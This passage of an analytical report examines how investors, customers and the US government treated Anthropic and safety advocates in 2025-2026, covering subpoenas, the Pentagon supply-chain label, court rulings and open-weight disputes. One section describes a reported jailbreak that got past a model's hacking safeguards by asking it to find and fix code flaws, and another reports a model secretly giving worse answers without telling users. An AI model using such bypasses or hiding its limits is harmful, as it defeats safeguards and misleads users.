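OpenAI had also tried to change SB 53. In a letter to Newsom's office, it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the main requirements. The final law has a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept federal rules on reporting incidents if they are about as strict as its own.

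### What the subpoenas cost

Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied to its objection. Kwon confirmed that Encode had refused some of the requests, and wrote that the period for gathering evidence had closed. No judge appears to have ruled on whether the subpoenas to the nonprofits were proper. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported a related ruling from 29 August, in which a magistrate judge told OpenAI to wait before seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company and any role Meta had in it. Some of the nine requests to Encode covered the same subjects, but the ruling was not about Encode.

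The recipient of a subpoena has to pay a lawyer to answer it, even if it produces no documents. Encode's Sunny Gandhi told Goldman that it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you", and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his working life. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

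The Midas Project reported a more specific loss. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the group because of news reports about the subpoena. If an insurer's letter confirmed this, it would be close to an actual penalty, though the insurers made the decision and OpenAI may not have expected it. Johnston wondered whether making critics uninsurable was the purpose, but offered no evidence.

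The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reported that Johnston suspected OpenAI of wanting to bury the groups in paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to approve its restructuring. OpenAI completed the restructuring that month. The subpoenas helped make other nonprofit leaders uneasy about the company, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*.

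TechCrunch reported that several nonprofit leaders would speak about these disputes only anonymously, because they feared retaliation. Their requests are good evidence that they were afraid, but not that anyone had threatened them. They are weak evidence about venture capitalists, since nonprofits rely on donations and don't need to sell shares. Calvin, Gandhi and Johnston used their names, but OpenAI had already sent subpoenas to their organizations, so they had less to lose by speaking than a group still hoping to avoid one.

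## What investors did when the government acted against Anthropic in 2026

The government harmed Anthropic twice in 2026, whereas Sacks's criticism in October 2025 had led to no known loss of a contract. In February the Pentagon began cutting the company off for refusing to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. In June an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models. During the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's biggest investors said little in public and looked for a compromise in private. Press accounts of those weeks do not describe any investor withdrawing money or threatening to.

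The two disputes show how investors treat a large company that is penalized for its position on safety. They are only indirect evidence of how investors would treat a founder who signs a letter, and neither was about a modest safety measure such as a testing law.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's rules for military users were looser than its rules for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical way to enforce these limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

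In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and on lethal decisions. Amodei argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. Defense officials replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal. They also did not want a supplier to have a veto over military decisions.

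On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. The threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label and ordered military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company.

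OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If he was right, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to letting Anthropic interpret them.

### What the label does to customers

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems, including those that contractors build for it. A hypothetical company that sells the Army repair-scheduling software built on Claude, and also uses Claude to write its advertisements, would have to rebuild the software with a different model. It could still use Claude for the advertisements, at least under the interpretation that Amodei (2026) gave customers on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. Hegseth's announcement would have banned that use too.

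Contractors could not tell which version the Pentagon would enforce. Microsoft (2026), which builds Claude into products it sells to the military, told the court that the Pentagon had given itself six months to switch but given contractors no time. Microsoft added that the government had never publicly taken such a step against an American company.

The uncertainty worried customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic about the risk of associating with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Anthropic told the court that full enforcement could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, though this was its own forecast for a lawsuit. A judge suspended much of the government's action within a month. The Pentagon contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to *Anthropic’s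 investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026).

### How the courts ruled

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
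| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Reason for the label | Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In the Pentagon's four-page justification, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought nobody would write that to a suspected saboteur. She also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

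The D.C. Circuit judges accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives did not matter. The Pentagon would eventually need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic decides how to train each one. The majority agreed that the company's campaigning on AI safety was protected speech but saw no sign that it had caused the exclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a supplier that openly states its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

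The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made the national-security case against Lin's ruling. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but that the military cannot base its plans on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for unrelated work.

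Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expected them to agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

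By both courts' accounts, Anthropic lost government work because it held to a position it had taken on safety grounds. This penalty was actually carried out, though by the government, and it may have been legal. The Washington ruling offers some reassurance to companies that support AI laws, since the majority treated that support as protected, but none to a military supplier that wants to limit how customers use its model.

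### Silence, diplomacy and open support

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth during the dispute and declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up, according to two people cited in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Other large investors also said nothing in public. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make things worse while a settlement was still possible. Another said Anthropic had asked them to keep quiet. Only that anonymous investor described the request, and Anthropic declined to comment, but at least some of the silence may have been at the company's request.

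Albergotti also wrote that nearly everyone he had spoken to in Silicon Valley, even people who disagreed with Anthropic's terms, thought companies should be able to set terms for government contracts without being punished. Such evidence of private opinions is unusual when people are silent in public. Those who kept quiet here were worried about angering the government, not other investors.

The investors did more in private. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that two venture firms with stakes in Anthropic, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted its executives, and that other investors called people they knew in the administration. They mainly wanted to stop the government from banning Claude at every Pentagon contractor. The investors told Anthropic that they supported it, but some complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonized officials he should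 have courted. One person briefed on the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". These complaints were about how Amodei handled the dispute, and the investors who made them could still have agreed with him about surveillance and weapons.

A few smaller investors spoke under their own names. Of those who talked to Mathews, Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said America's adversaries were developing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Anthropic had done the right thing even if it lost money. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital had published an essay in Italian praising Amodei. Mathews spoke to only six people who had invested, one of whom had recently sold, and that is too few to show which view was more common among investors.

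Larger companies mostly objected through trade associations. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, both major Anthropic investors, wrote that it was "concerned" about using the designation in a procurement dispute. Its letter did not name Anthropic. The council later joined TechNet and two other trade associations in a court brief about the harm to the technology sector, according to TechNet.

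Hundreds of technology workers signed an open letter asking the Pentagon to withdraw the label. They included employees of OpenAI, the coding company Cursor and the investment firm Salesforce Ventures, according to AI News Hub's *Hundreds of Tech Workers Urge Pentagon, Congress to Reverse Anthropic* (2026). In a separate letter on 5 March, 35 signatories from the military and the private sector asked Congress to investigate, according to Washington Technology's *Private sector, former military leaders urge Congress intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic dispute* (2026).

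Some investors went further and filed briefs in court. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists supporters in the Washington case as of April, including Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Mission Driven Finance and John O'Farrell, the former Andreessen Horowitz partner. The law firm representing several of them called them "values-led investors", according to Chambers (2026). Such investors choose investments partly on ethical grounds, so they had less to lose by taking a side. Amazon, Google, Lightspeed and Iconiq do not appear on the list under their own names, and nobody had filed in support of the Pentagon as of April.

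Microsoft, which had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, was the clearest exception among the large companies. Although it is a major Pentagon contractor, it asked the San Francisco court to pause the label and wrote that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or let machines start a war by themselves. Microsoft was careful to praise the military and call for negotiation in its brief. Amazon chose to stay silent, though Microsoft had shown that a large investor with defense contracts could support Anthropic openly.

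### How much power the shareholders had

Investors could complain to Amodei, but they had little power to overrule him. Google and Amazon each owned at least 10% of Anthropic, and Mathews counted about 270 other investors. Many of these had small stakes, some held indirectly through funds set up for the purpose. Any campaign to change the company's position would have had to unite investors who disagreed about it.

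Anthropic's legal structure made such a campaign even harder. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a shareholder couldn't simply argue that refusing the Pentagon was bad for business. Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group with no financial stake in the company, the power to choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic said when it announced the trust in 2023 that shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent only if a very large majority of shareholders agreed.

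Investors can also put pressure on a company by refusing it more money. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so it did not need more from them soon. But it was arranging for employees to sell shares and was widely expected to go public, and both plans depended on buyers. Amazon also had commercial power over Anthropic because it supplied the company with computing. But Anthropic was the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, so ending the relationship would have hurt both companies.

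Customers and employees also limited the investors' influence. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store after Amodei refused Hegseth's demand. Some investors told Reuters that he could no longer give in without alienating employees and the people who had just switched to Claude, so a shareholder who cared only about money could reasonably have wanted him to hold firm.

Anthropic does not seem to have had trouble raising money afterward. Its November share sale valued the company at about four times its early 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Rapid growth explains most of that increase, and the valuation might have been higher without the dispute. But a price that high is hard to reconcile with investors having punished the company for its stand.

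### The June shutdown

In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards against using it for hacking. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available, and a US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

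The government reportedly acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, wrote that Amazon had given the administration a report on one, and that the White House was worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a less alarming technique, which mostly involved asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said a demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

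This kind of request is difficult to block because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and a programmer repairing her own software may type much the same words as a hacker studying someone else's. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, said that its testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch and had not found a method that defeated them broadly. The government's letter gave no technical details, so outsiders could not check its reasons either.

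Amazon, one of Anthropic's two largest corporate shareholders, reportedly gave the government information that led to a shutdown of Anthropic's best products. This was the most surprising investor action reported in either dispute. Sharing the information is not evidence that Amazon wanted the shutdown. Companies often report security flaws to the authorities, and Amazon stood to lose money on its shares if the order did lasting damage. RANE's account does not suggest that Amazon asked for export controls or was reacting to Anthropic's views on AI laws. Calling this investor retaliation would require evidence of what Amazon requested and why.

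Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. The withdrawal was temporary. While the models were still off, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) described the shutdown as "a crisis of its own making", because the company had spent six months warning the world about AI and then released its most powerful model anyway. A developer that publicizes the dangers of its own products makes it easier for officials to justify acting against them. If other developers reach the same conclusion, they may publish less about the risks they find.

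### Objecting to regulation or to regulators

In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump partly because they disliked President Biden's AI policy. After the June shutdown, Techdirt accused them of caring about access to power rather than AI policy. Its editor, Mike Masnick, pointed to a 2024 podcast in which they complained at length that Biden would not meet them. Horowitz said they had asked the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission for a meeting at least six times. They spoke warmly of a three-hour dinner with Trump and of getting to know his family.

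The same podcast also contains evidence against the charge. The pair had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so they had some access. They also discussed policy in some detail, and said Trump had confirmed over dinner that he planned to repeal Biden's AI order. They may have sincerely opposed the order even if they also resented being ignored.

Biden's order mainly required a few developers to file reports, while the June order from Trump's Commerce Department forced a product off the market in one evening without published reasons. Horowitz had said in 2024, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." According to Anthropic, nobody had shown it a jailbreak that had led to harm. If Horowitz believed this, his own standard would have given him more reason to object to the June order than to Biden's.

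An investor who opposed Biden's rules but accepted the June order could reply that the order was a matter of national security. This would fit what Andreessen wrote in 2023 about China and about relying on existing laws, since export controls are existing law. The reply is a weaker defense of the order's breadth, because a ban on all foreigners also shut out citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

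The June order was aimed at one giant company, but it also affected the many startups that build their products on Anthropic's models. They lost access to two of those models without warning, and they had no published standard for predicting which model the government might restrict next. Anthropic argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model. A general law might burden thousands of startups, but a founder can budget for an annual report more easily than for an order like the one in June.

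An opponent of AI laws could consistently support the Pentagon's right to drop Claude, because a customer that refuses a supplier's terms isn't regulating anyone. But Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which would have restricted dealings between private companies. One would expect an investor who wants the government to leave markets alone to oppose that.

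Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned publicly against SB 1047, is not among the supporters listed in Anthropic's April brief. Its absence does not prove a double standard, since the firm had invested in OpenAI, a competitor, and had no known stake in Anthropic. Most other venture firms did not file either. A public defense of the June order by someone who had called Biden's reporting rules dangerous would be stronger evidence of a double standard than Masnick's inference from the 2024 podcast.

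Anthropic could face a similar accusation of inconsistency, because it had said that governments should be able to block unsafe models and then objected when one did. It answered that such a power should come from a law with a transparent and fair process, based on technical facts. That is a real distinction, and investors who treated Biden's order and Trump's differently may have had one too, but they would need to explain it as clearly.

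## Founders and investors who turned against Anthropic as customers and critics

In the spring and summer of 2026, startup founders and software executives began to complain openly about Anthropic, and some moved their work to cheaper models. Many objected to how it treated customers. It had launched a product that competed with a partner's, hidden a restriction in a new model and kept customers' data for 30 days. Others disliked its views on open-weight models or on slowing AI down. Some founders probably had both complaints, but a customer who leaves because Anthropic has become a competitor is not punishing it for its views on safety.

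The Wall Street Journal reported on this mood in late July. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* (2026) is a syndicated copy, and 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026) is a detailed summary by a Chinese news site.

### A supplier that became a competitor

Software companies pay Anthropic for access to Claude and build their own products on it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Design, which seemed to compete with Figma, a design software company and Anthropic partner. Mike Krieger, who helped lead the Anthropic team that built the tool, had resigned from Figma's board three days earlier.

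Three days after the launch, a Figma director asked the company's chief executive, Dylan Field, about Anthropic at a private event. Field was polite about Krieger, Upstarts Media reported, but said of Anthropic, "They were not consistently candid in their communications." Field probably chose these words deliberately, because OpenAI's board used nearly the same phrase when it fired Sam Altman in 2023. Sarah Sachs, head of AI at the note-taking company Notion, also attended. "Some companies might have been overly trusting," she said, as quoted in *Silicon Valley Turns on Anthropic as Safety Rhetoric Clashes With Commercial Ambition*.

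A supplier that enters its customers' market has a cost advantage. Suppose a design startup charges $20 a month per user and pays Anthropic $8 of that to use Claude, which leaves $12. If the same work costs Anthropic $3, it can sell a similar product for $15 and also keep $12. The startup would keep $7 if it matched that price.

Some founders told the Journal that Claude Design had been a wake-up call. They concluded that Anthropic might take their customers next, and seriously considered cheaper open-weight models, especially those from outside the leading American laboratories. They would have had the same concern even if Anthropic had opposed every AI law.

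### Hidden limits and stored data

Founders' distrust grew in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted version of its more powerful Mythos model. At first, Anthropic made Fable 5 give worse answers to some questions about developing AI without telling users. Researchers called this anticompetitive and said it made the model harder to evaluate. A researcher who asked Fable 5 to improve a training program and got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had restricted it.

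Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible, though it still refuses requests it flags as higher risk. A spokesperson said the limits were meant to stop foreign adversaries from using the models in ways that would create serious security risks.

Customers also complained that Anthropic stored Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, for what it called trust and safety purposes. It did not offer "zero data retention" for the model, under which an AI company keeps no copy of what customers send or of the answers. Some of the complaints came from companies that handle sensitive information, while other companies feared that Anthropic would train new models on their data and use those models to compete with them. According to 凤凰网科技, the spokesperson replied that employees could not see the stored conversations, that Anthropic had promised not to train on them, and that the rule covered only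 its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

Anthropic defended both practices as safety measures, but these customers were objecting to rules it had imposed on them, not to the laws it wanted for the whole industry. A supporter of AI safety laws could have been just as annoyed. Someone who wants developers to publish what their models can do has a particular reason to dislike a hidden restriction.

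Customers had another practical reason to find a second supplier that month, because the Commerce Department's order had cut them off from Fable 5 without warning.

### The dispute over open-weight models

In late July, companies and their employees published four statements about AI policy in less than a week.

| Statement | Date | Who made it | What it said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups' appeal to President Trump | Reported 24 July | Nearly 200 companies, including Y Combinator and Proton | The government should not ban Chinese open-weight models |
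| "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" | 24 July | 235 companies by early August, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Y Combinator | Open-weight models make AI safer and more competitive |
| "Our position on open-weights models" | 27 July | Anthropic | Anthropic has never sought a ban, but the most capable open models could be dangerous |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | 28 July | 1,134 employees of AI companies at first, and 1,324 by early August | The US government should support international work on tools for slowing AI |

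Constantin (2026) reported in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* that the startups told Trump a ban on Chinese models would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic. The startups had a financial interest, since many of them relied on the cheaper models. They also objected to the advantage a ban would give Anthropic, whether or not Anthropic wanted the ban.

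Microsoft organized the larger letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They added that a failure matters more if the most advanced AI consists of a few closed models. Researchers can examine open-weight models, find their weaknesses and repair them. Willison thought it reasonable for the signatories to worry about a ban after what the government had done to Fable 5.

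The letter also defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. A company might put a million questions to Claude and train a smaller model on the replies, giving it some of Claude's ability at a fraction of the cost. The letter called distillation a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with theft.

Anthropic did not sign. In his own statement, Amodei called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States, and said people could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were good for the public.

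Anthropic's position on distillation also helped its business, because competitors could use distillation to copy its products. Mark Suman, chief executive of the AI startup Maple, said Anthropic had distilled the entire internet without paying for it and was now telling others not to do the same. His complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't address the worry that a hostile government could cheaply copy a model's dangerous abilities.

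OpenAI signed the letter within hours of its release and Google then backed it, so Anthropic was one of the few prominent AI companies not among its supporters. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, praised Anthropic's products but told the Journal that its claims about risk did not stand up. He accused the company of frightening the public to gain leverage for regulation that would benefit it, an accusation similar to one Sacks made in 2025. Kevin Bryan, who studies innovation at the University of Toronto, defended Anthropic. He said that many people shared its concerns, that users immediately remove the safeguards from any open model, and that nobody can recall one after its release.

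On 25 July, supporters of open-weight models held a protest in downtown San Francisco that the chief executive of Hugging Face helped organize. Many of the protesters feared a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI. Mahesh Lambe, a researcher who took part, accused the leading laboratories of hoarding intelligence. The protest was therefore aimed at OpenAI as well as Anthropic, even though OpenAI had signed the letter.

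Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all owned shares in Anthropic when they signed a letter that Anthropic would not support. They openly disagreed with the company on a question of safety, but there is no report that any of them sold their shares or stopped doing business with Anthropic as a result.

### Pacing and the customers who want faster progress

"Pacing the Frontier" asked for the means to slow AI down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Its signatories worried that AI systems would speed up the development of their successors until people could no longer understand or control the results. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and Meta's chief scientist signed it, The Next Web reported. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

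Critics replied the same day. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Sinofsky, the former Microsoft executive who had also criticized the 2023 pledge, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Both objections concern the difficulty of slowing down alone, which the letter acknowledges. Catalini's is harder to answer, because a US law could bind every American developer but not a Chinese one. The same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' public statements were "overwhelmingly filled with doom", although his chief scientist had signed the letter.

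Anthropic had gone further than most of its competitors even before the letter. On 4 June it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. Amodei also suggested an agency that could test advanced models and stop a dangerous release, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. In September he published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In a later essay he asked for state and federal laws that would work as speed limits, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*. Amodei described the present in that essay as the most treacherous part of AI's development.

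In September, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some startups that bought models from the two companies were alarmed by their promises to slow down. Startups often design products for models that don't exist yet. Suppose a company sells software that checks contracts, and the best current model catches 80% of the errors. If its customers will pay the full price only at 95%, the company is relying on next year's model to stay in business. With a slowdown, it could run out of money before that model arrives.

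These customers had a financial reason to dislike pacing, but switching from Anthropic to OpenAI would not have helped them, because OpenAI had endorsed the same letter.

Investors who opposed AI regulation also objected. David Sacks, who by then chaired a White House council of advisers on science and technology, again warned of "regulatory capture", this time criticizing the AI companies' joint request for a government-led slowdown rather than Anthropic alone.

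### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on Twitter that he was leaving Anthropic because he was afraid of what AI companies were building. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to press accounts, he left two months before he would have received his shares. By 25 September, his posts had 173 million views.

Commentators disagreed about how this happened. Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that Coxon was "totally unaware" of the reaction he would cause. Many people had resigned over AI risk before, but the public had become more nervous during a year of striking advances and incidents. Goertzel, who also works on AI, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had belonged to an organized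 group of effective altruists before he joined either company, and that the group had helped him time and publicize his announcement. He accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. If Goertzel is right, the announcement was less spontaneous than it looked, but that doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Critics called the attacks on effective altruism a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

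### A study of the backlash

Many Twitter users began attacking AI safety advocates after Coxon's posts. Johnston (2026) tried to identify the attackers in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on 25 September in Model Republic, a Midas Project publication. Johnston founded the Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, so he was studying critics of his own side.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were spreading the criticism. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack. They included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, and arguing that existing liability laws made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time but rose sharply after Coxon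 resigned. Johnston thought Amodei's September essay had probably drawn attention to METR.

He concluded that a large part of the criticism came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry, the White House and political operatives. He named Andreessen Horowitz; Leading the Future, a political group the firm helps fund; and the *All-In* podcast, whose hosts include Sacks and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya. He also named Innovation Council Action, a political group that opposes AI regulation and that Sacks endorsed when it started in March 2026.

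The study has limits, some of which Johnston acknowledged. He wrote that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI and deserve skepticism too. He found that critics with no known ties to the industry, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, posted heavily, as did a few people on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype. He described other commentators' links to the industry as uncertain. He also looked mainly at Twitter, where technology workers are unusually active.

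The method also makes it hard to show that anyone coordinated the attacks. Johnston searched for tweets that criticized safety advocates, so he would have found plenty of critics even if most people on Twitter disagreed with them. A post that millions of people see will draw a burst of angry replies whether or not anyone organizes them. Better evidence of coordination would be records of payment, or several accounts using the same unusual wording within minutes of each other. A fair comparison would apply the same searches to the people who praised Coxon, some of whom work for groups with their own wealthy donors.

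One of the nine categories, the argument that liability law can substitute for new regulation, is an ordinary policy position, not an attack on anyone. Counting it alongside insults makes the campaign against people look larger than it was.

Johnston called the surge of support for AI safety after Coxon's resignation a "preference cascade", the sudden release of hidden opinions that Kuran described. He cited Blue Rose Research polling, which suggested that public attention to AI grew more in one week than in the previous year. But people can start paying attention to a subject without having hidden an opinion on it. Showing that a preference cascade occurred would require evidence that people had privately worried about AI before September and kept quiet.

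### Paid posts and Innovation Council Action

More direct evidence of payment came later, in November, when Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that companies or political groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X over more than a year. The influencers linked to articles that defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers", apparently through a marketing company called Urban Legend. Radauskas (2026) wrote in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* that the campaigns also promoted posts against Anthropic.

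Most of the posts had no sponsorship label, so Model Republic had to infer the payments. One influencer labeled a post as an advertisement. It mentioned Build American AI, a group that does not disclose its donors and has links to Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action. This is good evidence that somebody paid for some of the hostility toward safety advocates, but it doesn't show who paid for most of it or how much of the criticism was sincere.

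The ties between Innovation Council Action and Sacks became clearer that month. A Utah company filing listed three directors for the group, two of whom, Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, were senior executives at Craft Ventures, the venture firm Sacks founded (Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*). A Craft spokesperson said the firm was not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Innovation Council Action and the White House did not answer Hashim's request for comment.

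The group had less money than its early publicity suggested. It launched with a claimed $100 million under Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, but Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* described a slow start, with a defunct political committee and a little-watched YouTube video.

Johnston's examples are arguments and insults, so they are public criticism rather than boycott calls, even if someone secretly paid for them. Secret payment does make criticism more misleading, because a founder who sees dozens of seemingly independent people mocking safety advocates may overestimate the risk of speaking up.

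### Who left Anthropic, and why

The people who complained to The Wall Street Journal mostly described their own decisions. None of those quoted by 凤凰网科技 urged other companies to boycott Anthropic over its views on safety. Sachs came closest to giving advice when she said some companies had trusted Anthropic too much, but she was talking about competition. The article did not identify any contract that Anthropic had lost.

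Clearer cases of lost business appeared in October, and they were about price. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarized reporting that OpenAI had won business from Anthropic with large discounts. The software company Rippling moved its coding work to OpenAI, which also offered discounts to the coding company Replit, the training company DataCamp and an American bank. Anthropic had made this easier by being strict about discounts for customers who had used up what they had bought, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*.

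A customer who wanted to punish a company for supporting pacing would have had little reason to choose OpenAI, because it had endorsed the pacing letter and Altman had spoken publicly about the need to slow down. A customer angry about open-weight models might have preferred OpenAI, since it signed the July letter and Anthropic didn't, but Parekh gave price as the reason.

Many other customers were trying to spend less on AI that autumn. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reported that speakers at a September conference said open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were helping businesses control their costs. In November, large customers were renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers (Palazzolo, in *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting*). With so many customers looking for savings, a company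 that disliked Amodei's politics could leave Anthropic and truthfully say it was saving money.

### Revenue and the share listing

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the same months as the open-weights dispute, the pacing letter and Coxon's resignation. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, nearly ten times the $7 billion rate of October 2025. Growth was still fast but had slowed by October 2026, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. Discounts from OpenAI and cheap open models could explain the slowdown without customers having any political motive.

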